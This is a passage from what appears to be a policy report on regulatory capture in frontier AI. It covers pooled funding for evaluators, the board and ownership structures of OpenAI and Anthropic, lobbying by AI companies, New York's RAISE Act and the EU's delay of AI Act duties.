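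Only the pooled fund comes close to the Gujarat experiment. It would separate the payer from the evaluator and allow for repeat checks, though the administrator would match evaluators to jobs by expertise rather than at random. It would not pay a bonus for accuracy, but an evaluator that reached unsupported conclusions would have to redo the analysis at its own expense.

### What independence might cost

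Gujarat's fund paid auditors almost twice the usual price. Frontier developers could easily afford that, so the expertise and time required are a more serious concern than the money.

A fund's administrator might have little choice of evaluator, because few are qualified and many of those have ties to developers. Suppose eight organisations qualify for a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If three lack the right specialists and three more have to step aside because of financial ties, the administrator would have two to choose from. Assigning evaluators at random from such a small field would do little to protect their independence, and ignoring the conflicts would defeat the fund's purpose.

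Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. If that takes three months, an evaluator with a one-year assignment spends a quarter of it learning, compared with a twelfth for a three-year assignment. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need this kind of learning period. But longer assignments also give evaluators more time to become friends with the developer's staff.

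Access could also become slower. Under Kalkar's plan, an evaluator would write down in advance what information it needed, the oversight body would decide whether the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. This could take longer than a developer is willing to delay a release, unless the law requires the developer to wait. Developers may also share more with evaluators they trust. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's, and might give an evaluator it didn't know only what the law required. The best safeguard is probably the rule allowing an evaluator to report that it saw too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information.

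AI evaluations also have no check as dependable as a second water sample. Gujarat's engineers used the same equipment and methods as the auditors, so a large difference between their readings usually meant that someone had cheated or been careless. Two honest AI evaluators could disagree about whether a model would deceive its users because they used different tests or interpreted the same behaviour differently. If the fund paid for accuracy before anyone had agreed how to measure it, evaluators would learn to agree with whoever checked their work. Paying for accuracy would make more sense for narrow questions, such as whether a model's safeguards block a known list of attacks.

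Developers could also influence the pool, and would have good reason to lobby over its budget, its rules and the choice of administrator. A voluntary pool would be even more vulnerable because it would rely on developers to keep contributing. Meta set up a trust with an initial $130 million to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on its platforms. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on the company to add more. Compulsory fees would remove this problem, although politicians who wanted gentler tests could still cut the fees or appoint a friendly administrator.

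A captured pool could do more damage than a captured evaluator, because all the evaluators it paid could make the same mistakes. A government that sets up a pool should therefore leave room for evaluators who don't need the pool's money, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, and give them enough access to contradict findings the pool paid for.

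## Investors, founders and the boards of AI companies

An evaluator's warning matters only if someone with power over the model's release acts on it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the directors are supposed to have that power, and both companies have tried to stop investors from overruling them on safety. But investors can also influence a board in ways other than voting.

### How capital reaches a board

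Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, so whoever holds most of the votes can replace a board that delays a profitable product. A company can separate ownership from voting power by giving its shares different voting rights. An investor with a tenth of the company might then cast half the votes, while one with a seventh might have no vote at all.

Investors without votes can attach conditions to their money. According to press reports, investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if the company had not changed its structure within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led the next round, could cut that round from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI's directors remained free to reject the restructuring, but they would then have had to raise up to $20 billion elsewhere.

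Suppliers of computing power have leverage because a developer can't train or run its models without it. A supplier that also owns shares in the developer gains from fast growth through both its sales and its stake. Suppose a delayed release cuts a developer's market value by $20 billion and its chip orders by $1 billion. An investor with a 5% stake loses $1 billion, and a chip maker with the same stake also loses its profit on the cancelled orders.

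Employees can also pressure a board, since many hold much of their wealth in the company's shares. If a delay cuts the share price by 10%, an engineer with $3 million in shares loses $300,000. OpenAI's directors discovered that a board can't replace hundreds of unhappy employees at once.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' profits, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board and no vote in choosing its members.

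On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

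OpenAI's staff had a large financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at around $86 billion, about three times its valuation earlier that year. Few buyers would have paid that for a company without a chief executive or most of its researchers. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

Employees may have had other reasons to sign the letter. The directors had told them almost nothing about why they dismissed Altman, so many may have trusted him more than the board. Some may have believed that OpenAI's collapse would damage its mission more than Altman could. Signing also carried little financial risk, because Microsoft had promised to match their pay. A researcher could try to separate these motives by comparing employees who were about to sell shares with recent hires who had none to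 sell, but more than 90% of the staff signed, so there would be little difference to find.

People disagree about why OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new board commissioned a review from an outside law firm, which found that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not a concern about AI safety. The board published only a summary of the review. The two accounts are partly compatible, since directors can lose trust in someone partly because of what he told them about safety.

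This was not a clear case of capture. The staff and Microsoft had a financial motive to oppose Altman's dismissal, but nobody has shown that the staff would have accepted it without that motive, or that the public is worse off because he stayed. The episode shows that directors can have full legal authority and still be forced to reverse a decision within a week. Microsoft had no votes, but it influenced the outcome as much as any shareholder could have, because it supplied OpenAI's computing, had a licence to use its technology and could afford to hire its entire staff.

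### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with both offices, OpenAI abandoned that version in May 2025.

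OpenAI completed a different restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, with 26% going to the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and about 27% to Microsoft. Investors exchanged their capped profits for ordinary shares. Under the old rules, someone who had invested $10 million at the start could never have earned more than $1 billion, and the nonprofit would have received everything above the caps. The foundation now gets a share of all OpenAI's growth, but it gave up most of its claim on the very largest gains. Compared with the old rules, this leaves it better off if OpenAI does fairly well, but probably worse off if OpenAI becomes worth a large part of the world economy.

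In exchange for not opposing the change, the two attorneys general obtained several conditions:

- The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
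- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, had to be people who do not sit on the company's board.

OpenAI appears to have met the one-year deadline about a month early. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined it in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

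Requiring only two separate directors is a weak safeguard, though, because if most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, they are largely supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did. But she doubts that directors who serve on both boards can ignore the potential profits. She also points out that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI governs itself, because the law requires it to publish so little.

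The safety committee can halt a release, but only if it chooses to step in. Under OpenAI's safety rules, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee, which meets from time to time, has to notice a problem, understand it and overrule the chief executive, probably within days of the planned launch.

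The conditions still have one advantage over the safeguards OpenAI had in 2023, because public officials can enforce them. An attorney general owns no shares in OpenAI and, unlike its staff, can't be hired away by Microsoft. Elon Musk, by contrast, sued too late to get a ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its original purpose.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI before the crisis there, chose a different way to protect their board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five people with no financial interest in the company, who would gradually gain the power to choose most of its directors. The trustees would therefore not lose money personally if a delay halved the share price.

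The lawyers who designed the trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of shareholders could act as a failsafe against its trustees. This is a sensible precaution against foolish or corrupt trustees, but it could also allow investors to remove trustees whose decisions reduce their returns. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) raised this objection and asked how large the supermajority had to be.

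For about three years, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that its trust could resist investors, because the company kept the trust agreement private. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October that the terms were still undisclosed. Anthropic filed the agreement publicly four days later, when it applied to list its shares.

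The trust now elects four of the seven directors, but one of the four seats needs further approval, so it can fill only three on its own. Empty seats have also weakened it. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke any tie. The trust's fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, had joined only in April, so its directors had held a majority for a few weeks at most.

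The trustees, not Anthropic's investors, weakened the trust by being slow to fill that seat. Nobody forced them to leave it empty.

The trustees also choose their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee. American stock exchanges usually require independent directors on such committees, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board. The exemption allows a senior manager to sit on the committee that hears about the trust's candidates first. Advance notice gives management time to argue against a candidate it expects to be difficult, but not the power to veto one.

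Trustees can also leave the trust for jobs at Anthropic. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left it in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and the chance of a senior job there later may give them one. A waiting period of a year or two would remove most of the temptation with few drawbacks.

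The remaining trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. This seems fair, since none of the four made their name in AI safety. They would be well placed to notice that management was misleading the board, but less so to notice that a technical argument for releasing a model was wrong.

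### The founders' majority

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its seven founders received a power that the trust does not have. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares.

| Holder | Class | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven founders, jointly | F (one share) | None | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors |
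| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | None | Elects and removes four directors |
| Employees other than the founders | E | None | Certain limited matters |
| Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | A | Yes | The other 49.9% on general matters |
| Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | N | Yes | None, except where the law requires |

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, they own about a tenth of the company. If they give away 80% of that, as they have promised, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Issuing more shares to the public won't reduce their share of the vote.

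A majority of the founders decides how to vote the joint share, and if they can't agree, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Four people can therefore decide a general vote today, and two could if only three founders remained.

Even after the founders' share lapses, outside investors would find it hard to take over. The board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, as KSL reports. In any one year, shareholders could not replace all the directors they elect, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

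Employees also have a vote. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Under the original design, people worried that Google, Amazon and other large investors might override the trustees. If he is right, that power has moved to people who work at Anthropic.

Employees' votes are hard to predict. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and might defend a trust that insisted on caution. But they also own shares, and at OpenAI almost the entire staff sided with the chief executive against the board. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under documents filed with the prospectus, employees lose their voting shares if they go to work for a competitor. The rule reasonably stops rivals from gaining votes at Anthropic, but it also makes dissent slightly harder, because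 a researcher who resigns in protest and joins Google DeepMind has no further say.

### Suppliers that own shares

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the November sale, according to Zinner. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft, which all supply Anthropic with chips or computing, directly or through partners, bought more shares in a private sale at the same time. So did the memory maker Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. These new shares are non-voting.

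Like Microsoft at OpenAI in 2023, Anthropic's suppliers have no votes, but they may have other leverage. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, Rijo reports, but Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version of the contract. If holding back a model made Anthropic miss a target, it might lose access to some of Google's money as well as the sales. Directors would know this when they voted, even if Google never mentioned it.

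Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay the rent on Anthropic's chips, without handing over any cash. Each loan normally grows at 9% a year, but a loan taken out during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" grows at 13%. On $10 billion borrowed at the higher rate, the extra interest would be about $400 million in the first year. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, so it now leases chips to the company, lends it money and owns part of it.

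However, buying shares can reduce a supplier's leverage. Before the sale, Anthropic could ask Google for another $20 billion if Anthropic met certain conditions. Zinner explains that Google's purchase of about $10 billion in shares counted towards that sum. Anthropic received the money immediately, and Google can't take it back if a later release is late. AMD likewise paid $2.5 billion that had previously depended on the delivery and deployment of its chips. A director who wants to delay a model would much rather the company already had the money than still had to meet conditions to get it.

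Anthropic is also less dependent on any one supplier than OpenAI was on Microsoft in 2023, because it buys computing power from several competing companies. As Zinner acknowledges, no public evidence shows that any of these suppliers has used its contract to press for a release, so these relationships count as ties on the ladder of evidence.

Anthropic's own spending commitments may put more pressure on its board than any supplier does. It has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, almost all of it on computing. It can keep that promise only if its revenue grows enormously, which requires it to keep releasing better models.

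### Whether founders are a safer choice than investors

The case for founder control is that without it, directors may have to put shareholders' financial interests first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run an important public forum, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may weigh other interests, but that freedom is of little use if shareholders can replace them for using it. At Anthropic, outside shareholders don't have the power to do so.

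Founder control is also common and has often paid off for investors. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures don't show that founder control caused the higher returns, because the most promising companies can dictate terms to investors and may have done well for reasons unrelated to voting rights. The figures also cover only shareholders' returns, and a company can be very profitable while releasing unsafe products.

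Critics reply that founders are themselves unusually large investors. At the offer price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the price would cost each of them $2 billion. Their charitable pledges only partly reduce the incentive to protect the price, since a lower price also shrinks their gifts. Founders may also favour a release for reasons besides money, such as wanting to beat a rival or sincerely believing that the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead. Voting rules that keep out impatient investors do not address either motive.

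Few outsiders can intervene if the founders go wrong. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that only a shareholder or group that has held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year can go to court to enforce the trust agreement. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, with about a third of the shares carrying no votes, that would take a stake of around $100 billion. Shareholders who believe the directors are neglecting the company's public purpose need a much smaller stake, because Delaware law lets them sue a listed public benefit corporation over this with $2 million in shares. People who own no shares can't sue on that ground, even though the company exists partly for their benefit.

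The trustees, the company itself and the founders' group can also enforce the trust agreement. Most of them either run the trust or are the people it is supposed to check. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of" the trustees. The founders helped choose the first trustees.

Anthropic's structure therefore looks strong against outside investors, such as Google or a pension fund, who might demand a reckless release. It looks weak against the company's seven wealthy founders persuading themselves that a dangerous model is safe, because protection against that depends on the trust, which is slow to make appointments and has limited technical expertise. OpenAI has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its investors have more conventional rights, and its board shares directors with the foundation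 that supervises it, but two attorneys general who don't answer to Altman can hold the company to its conditions.

Neither arrangement is capture under the definition used here, because no one has identified a release that a more independent board would have stopped. Wealthy insiders have gained formal power at Anthropic, which counts as influence. Whether this harms the public depends on decisions that the founders and trustees have mostly not had to make yet.

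### What a costly delay would test

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes if public benefit becomes costly. The most useful case would be one where management wants to release a model, directors refuse because of a safety finding, the company loses a lot of money, and the directors keep their seats. The directors who dismissed Altman loosely met the first half of this standard, since they overruled the most powerful person in the company at great expense, but they didn't keep their seats. There appears to be no public case of directors at either company overruling management to delay a model.

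At Anthropic, the decision may not even reach the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore act mainly through the directors they choose. Frazier found no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on a dangerous release. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They need approval from both the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is creating unavoidable risks anyway.

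That exception covers an important temptation, because the argument that "our rivals will do it regardless" could justify almost any release. But it leaves out the simpler case in which management wrongly believes a model is safe.

Sharma, who advises on AI standards, thinks boards should decide before a crisis who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, who may override it and what happens to managers who ignore a safeguard. Sharma also thinks anyone who overrides a pause should have to record the reasons before the release, and that boards should ask the finance chief to work out what a 90-day delay would cost.

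Anthropic could easily afford such a delay. It had about $131 billion on hand before it listed, according to Mowshowitz, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale. The total is about 3.5 times the $70.7 billion it has contracted to pay in the year after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. If holding back a model for 90 days cost it 25% of that revenue, it would lose $4.2 billion, or less than 2% of that total cash.

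If the delay led investors to expect slower growth and the share price fell by 10%, shareholders would lose about $150 billion on paper, more than thirty times the lost revenue. The founders, staff and suppliers would share in that loss. Raising so much money has made Anthropic's board better able to afford caution, but everyone around the board now has more to lose if it is cautious.

If no delay ever becomes public, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the board is too weak to object or managers drop risky plans because they expect it to object. To tell the difference, outsiders would need records of what management first proposed, what the safety staff advised and what the directors changed. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish such records a year or two after each release, when the commercial details would be worth little to a rival. The attorneys general could ask OpenAI for them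 now.

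## Lobbying and expertise in the writing of AI rules

If a company's board approves a dangerous release, only the law can overrule it, so AI companies care a good deal about what the law requires. To influence it, they can pay lobbyists, supply facts that officials lack, hire officials and their staff, or fund groups that present themselves as independent. American companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying, but much of the other activity leaves no public record.

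### What the companies spend on lobbyists

Eleven large technology companies and their leading trade associations spent $41 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, but its total comes from official filings that anyone can check. Four years ago, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists.

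The frontier AI companies started with low lobbying spending but have increased it fastest. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Second-quarter filings collected by Issue One (2026) show that they still spend much less than the older companies.

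| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI account for about a sixth of this total. Issue One (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for the same six companies in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, and *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) describes a spike in lobbying spending across the major AI companies in the same months.

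These totals cover everything a company lobbies about, so Meta's figure includes lobbying that has little to do with AI. They also don't separate money spent supporting strict rules from money spent opposing them. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* instead counts spending by subject, and finds that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

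Organisations on the European Union's lobbying register report their costs yearly, usually for the last complete financial year, so most figures for 2026 will not appear until 2027. In October 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, estimated from the register that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the AI meetings registered by senior European Commission figures in 2023 were with industry.

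The companies spend very little on lobbying relative to what they earn. Anthropic spent about as much on lobbying in the second quarter as it earned in 15 minutes of the third. If spending another million dollars reliably produced a more favorable law, the company would presumably spend far more. Extra lobbyists may add little once a company can meet anyone it likes, or companies may get most of their influence in other ways.

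### Who knows enough to write the rules

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly pointed to routes of influence other than donations. The 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, were with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of possible routes and asked which ones mattered. Agenda-setting came up most often, followed by direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, which came up in 13 interviews. Influence through academics came up in ten, and companies' control over what officials find out in nine. Only four experts considered donations important, but the interviews took place before the AI industry's super PACs began spending heavily on elections.

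Companies can influence AI rules by making their own safety commitments first. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on how it would test and protect its models, and several companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House the same year. Some experts thought that such documents become the starting point for law. A law that requires companies to follow their own safety policies makes violations punishable, but it also lets the companies decide what those policies require.

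A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to disputing a battle plan with generals who have all the statistics. Some of what companies tell officials is useful, though. The same staffer recalled a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. Their evidence mixed useful information with points that suited their employer. A legislator without independent advice can't easily separate the two.

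The interviews show which routes experts mention, but not how well those routes work. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, and the list may have prompted some answers. No AI rules were in force yet, so the experts had little to say about enforcement.

Tran and colleagues looked for information capture in the public record of comments to American agencies. An agency planning a rule usually has to invite written comments and consider them. If companies dominate by supplying most of the evidence, their comments should contain a lot of it. Tran's team used an AI model to extract every source cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal notices, after testing the model on about 100 documents they had labelled by hand. They then compared comments of the same length.

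| Who commented | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

A business comment of typical length cites about four sources, while a university comment of the same length would cite nine or ten. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Some organisations, not only companies, rely heavily on their own work. Of all citations to a commenter's own organisation's material, 55% came from 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses.

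This is good evidence that companies don't overwhelm agencies with research through public comments. It is weaker evidence about information capture in general, because citations are only one kind of information. A developer that explains why its own safeguards failed gives the agency information that no university could, without citing anything. The study also left out reports attached to comments. Companies may also leave legal arguments to their trade associations, which cited laws more than three times as often as businesses did.

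Fewer citations also do not mean less influence. Tran and colleagues could not measure what the comments achieved, since many of the notices have not led to a rule. They describe research on other subjects which found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite a survey in which 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. On AI, companies have the most data, and they can also share it in private meetings.

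### What news coverage can tell us

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 tactics of influence, ranging from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and two researchers checked each of 100 news articles for them. They recorded 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempting to shape public debate, and breaking or stretching existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15.

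The count depends heavily on which articles the researchers picked. They took 25 from a collection they had built of articles on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and only 3% of the second. The count also depends on the judgement of the two readers, who gave identical labels to 21 articles and had no label in common for 35 before they discussed their differences.

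Most of the tactics would not be capture under the definition used here, even if they worked. For example, a company that trains a model on copyrighted books without permission may be breaking the law, but it hasn't changed the law. The label for governments that adopt the industry's framing would also fit an official who reached the same view independently. Reporters also can't cover private meetings they don't know about. Birhane's team acknowledges the main limit, and one member says in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens losing their say.

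The paper is most useful as a list of things to check. Its disclosed funders include the European AI & Society Fund, which backs groups that campaign for stronger AI rules. By the standard applied to company-funded work, this funding is a reason to examine the paper's labels closely, and its published definitions make this easier.

### Hiring officials and funding allies

Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs and had a reputation as a critic of technology companies. After leaving office, he became an adviser to the French AI developer Mistral and a shareholder in it, and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. The final Act still regulates general-purpose models, though many open models have lighter duties. In the United States, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, took a policy job at Microsoft,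 which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Wei and colleagues report both cases, but neither shows whether the job changes affected officials' decisions.

The experts they interviewed disagreed about how much such moves matter. Some saw no serious problem yet, while others expected one once agencies began enforcing AI rules, because very few people both understand the subject and would not want to work in the industry afterwards. Officials can also have a conflict of interest without changing jobs. Birhane and colleagues found ten instances of the revolving door in the articles they studied, and in four of them the official owned part of a company while in office.

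Better evidence comes from other fields. The study of American patent examiners described earlier found that examiners were more generous to firms that later hired them. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied former congressional staff who became lobbyists. Their revenue fell by an average of 24% when the senator they had worked for left office. Their knowledge of policy hadn't changed, so clients must have been paying partly for access to the senator. The result doesn't show that the senators changed their votes.

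A company can also gain allies by donating to nonprofits. *Hall of Mirrors*, a study by Bertrand and colleagues, linked company grants to nonprofits' comments on federal rules. It also found that when nonprofits commented alongside a company that had funded them, the agency's discussion of the rule was closer to the company's own comments. The companies may have timed their grants for when the nonprofits already agreed with them, and an agency can change its discussion of a rule without changing the rule itself. Nobody appears to have repeated this study for AI.

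### New York's RAISE Act

In March 2025 two New York legislators, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, introduced the RAISE Act to regulate frontier AI models. An early version required yearly audits by outsiders, but legislators dropped this requirement before passing the bill in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature pass a set of changes in the new year.

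| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Version agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Mainly those with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Dangerous models | No release if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
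| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | State attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator |

Technology trade groups had pressed Hochul to veto or weaken the bill. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and several universities, ran advertisements against it. AI safety campaigners and a group of parents asked her to sign it unchanged. Hochul first proposed replacing most of the text with that of SB 53, a milder law California had passed in September, then agreed with the legislators on a version between the two. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

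The bill moved towards what the industry had lobbied for, but Hochul had other reasons to copy California. Companies can comply more easily if two large states have matching laws. Days before she signed, President Trump had also issued an order threatening legal action against states over their AI laws, which gave her a reason to align with another state. There is also a respectable argument for the new revenue threshold. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold based on a model's features soon covers smaller firms, because today's frontier model is ordinary within a few years. Ball would regulate companies instead of models, and a revenue threshold does roughly that.

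The smaller fines probably matter less than they seem to. Anthropic now earns $10 million in about 80 minutes and $1 million in eight, so neither fine would deter it much. Losing the ban on dangerous releases is more serious, because the ban would have given New York a legal ground to object to a model that the company's own board had approved. Whether the public is worse off without it depends on whether a court could have judged the danger of a release sensibly, which reasonable people disagree about.

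If this was capture, it was weak capture, because New York still has more protection than before. The state requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

### The EU's delay

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission's spokesman said there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one in November.

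The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 (a delay of 16 months) and, for AI built into products such as machinery, 2 August 2028 (a delay of a year). Both delays are somewhat shorter than the executives had asked for.

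Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. The order of events is consistent with that, but also with the Commission having run out of time. The standards bodies that were supposed to explain how to comply had fallen well behind schedule, so a careful company would have had to guess what the law required. Several member states had not yet chosen an authority to enforce the rules, and some governments also wanted a delay.

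One of Wei and colleagues' European interviewees suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the standards committees down. Companies have more people and money to spare for these committees than anyone else does. If the suspicion is right, the industry helped cause the lateness that justified the delay. But it is a single interviewee's suspicion, and committees of volunteers writing technical standards for a new field can be slow without deliberate obstruction.

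The amendment loosened the law, but it also banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people. It has limited bearing on whether a catastrophically dangerous model could get past the rules, because the AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and those duties began in August 2025. The people most exposed to the delay are those whom a faulty system wrongly turns down for a job or a loan before the end of 2027.

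### Attempts to override the states

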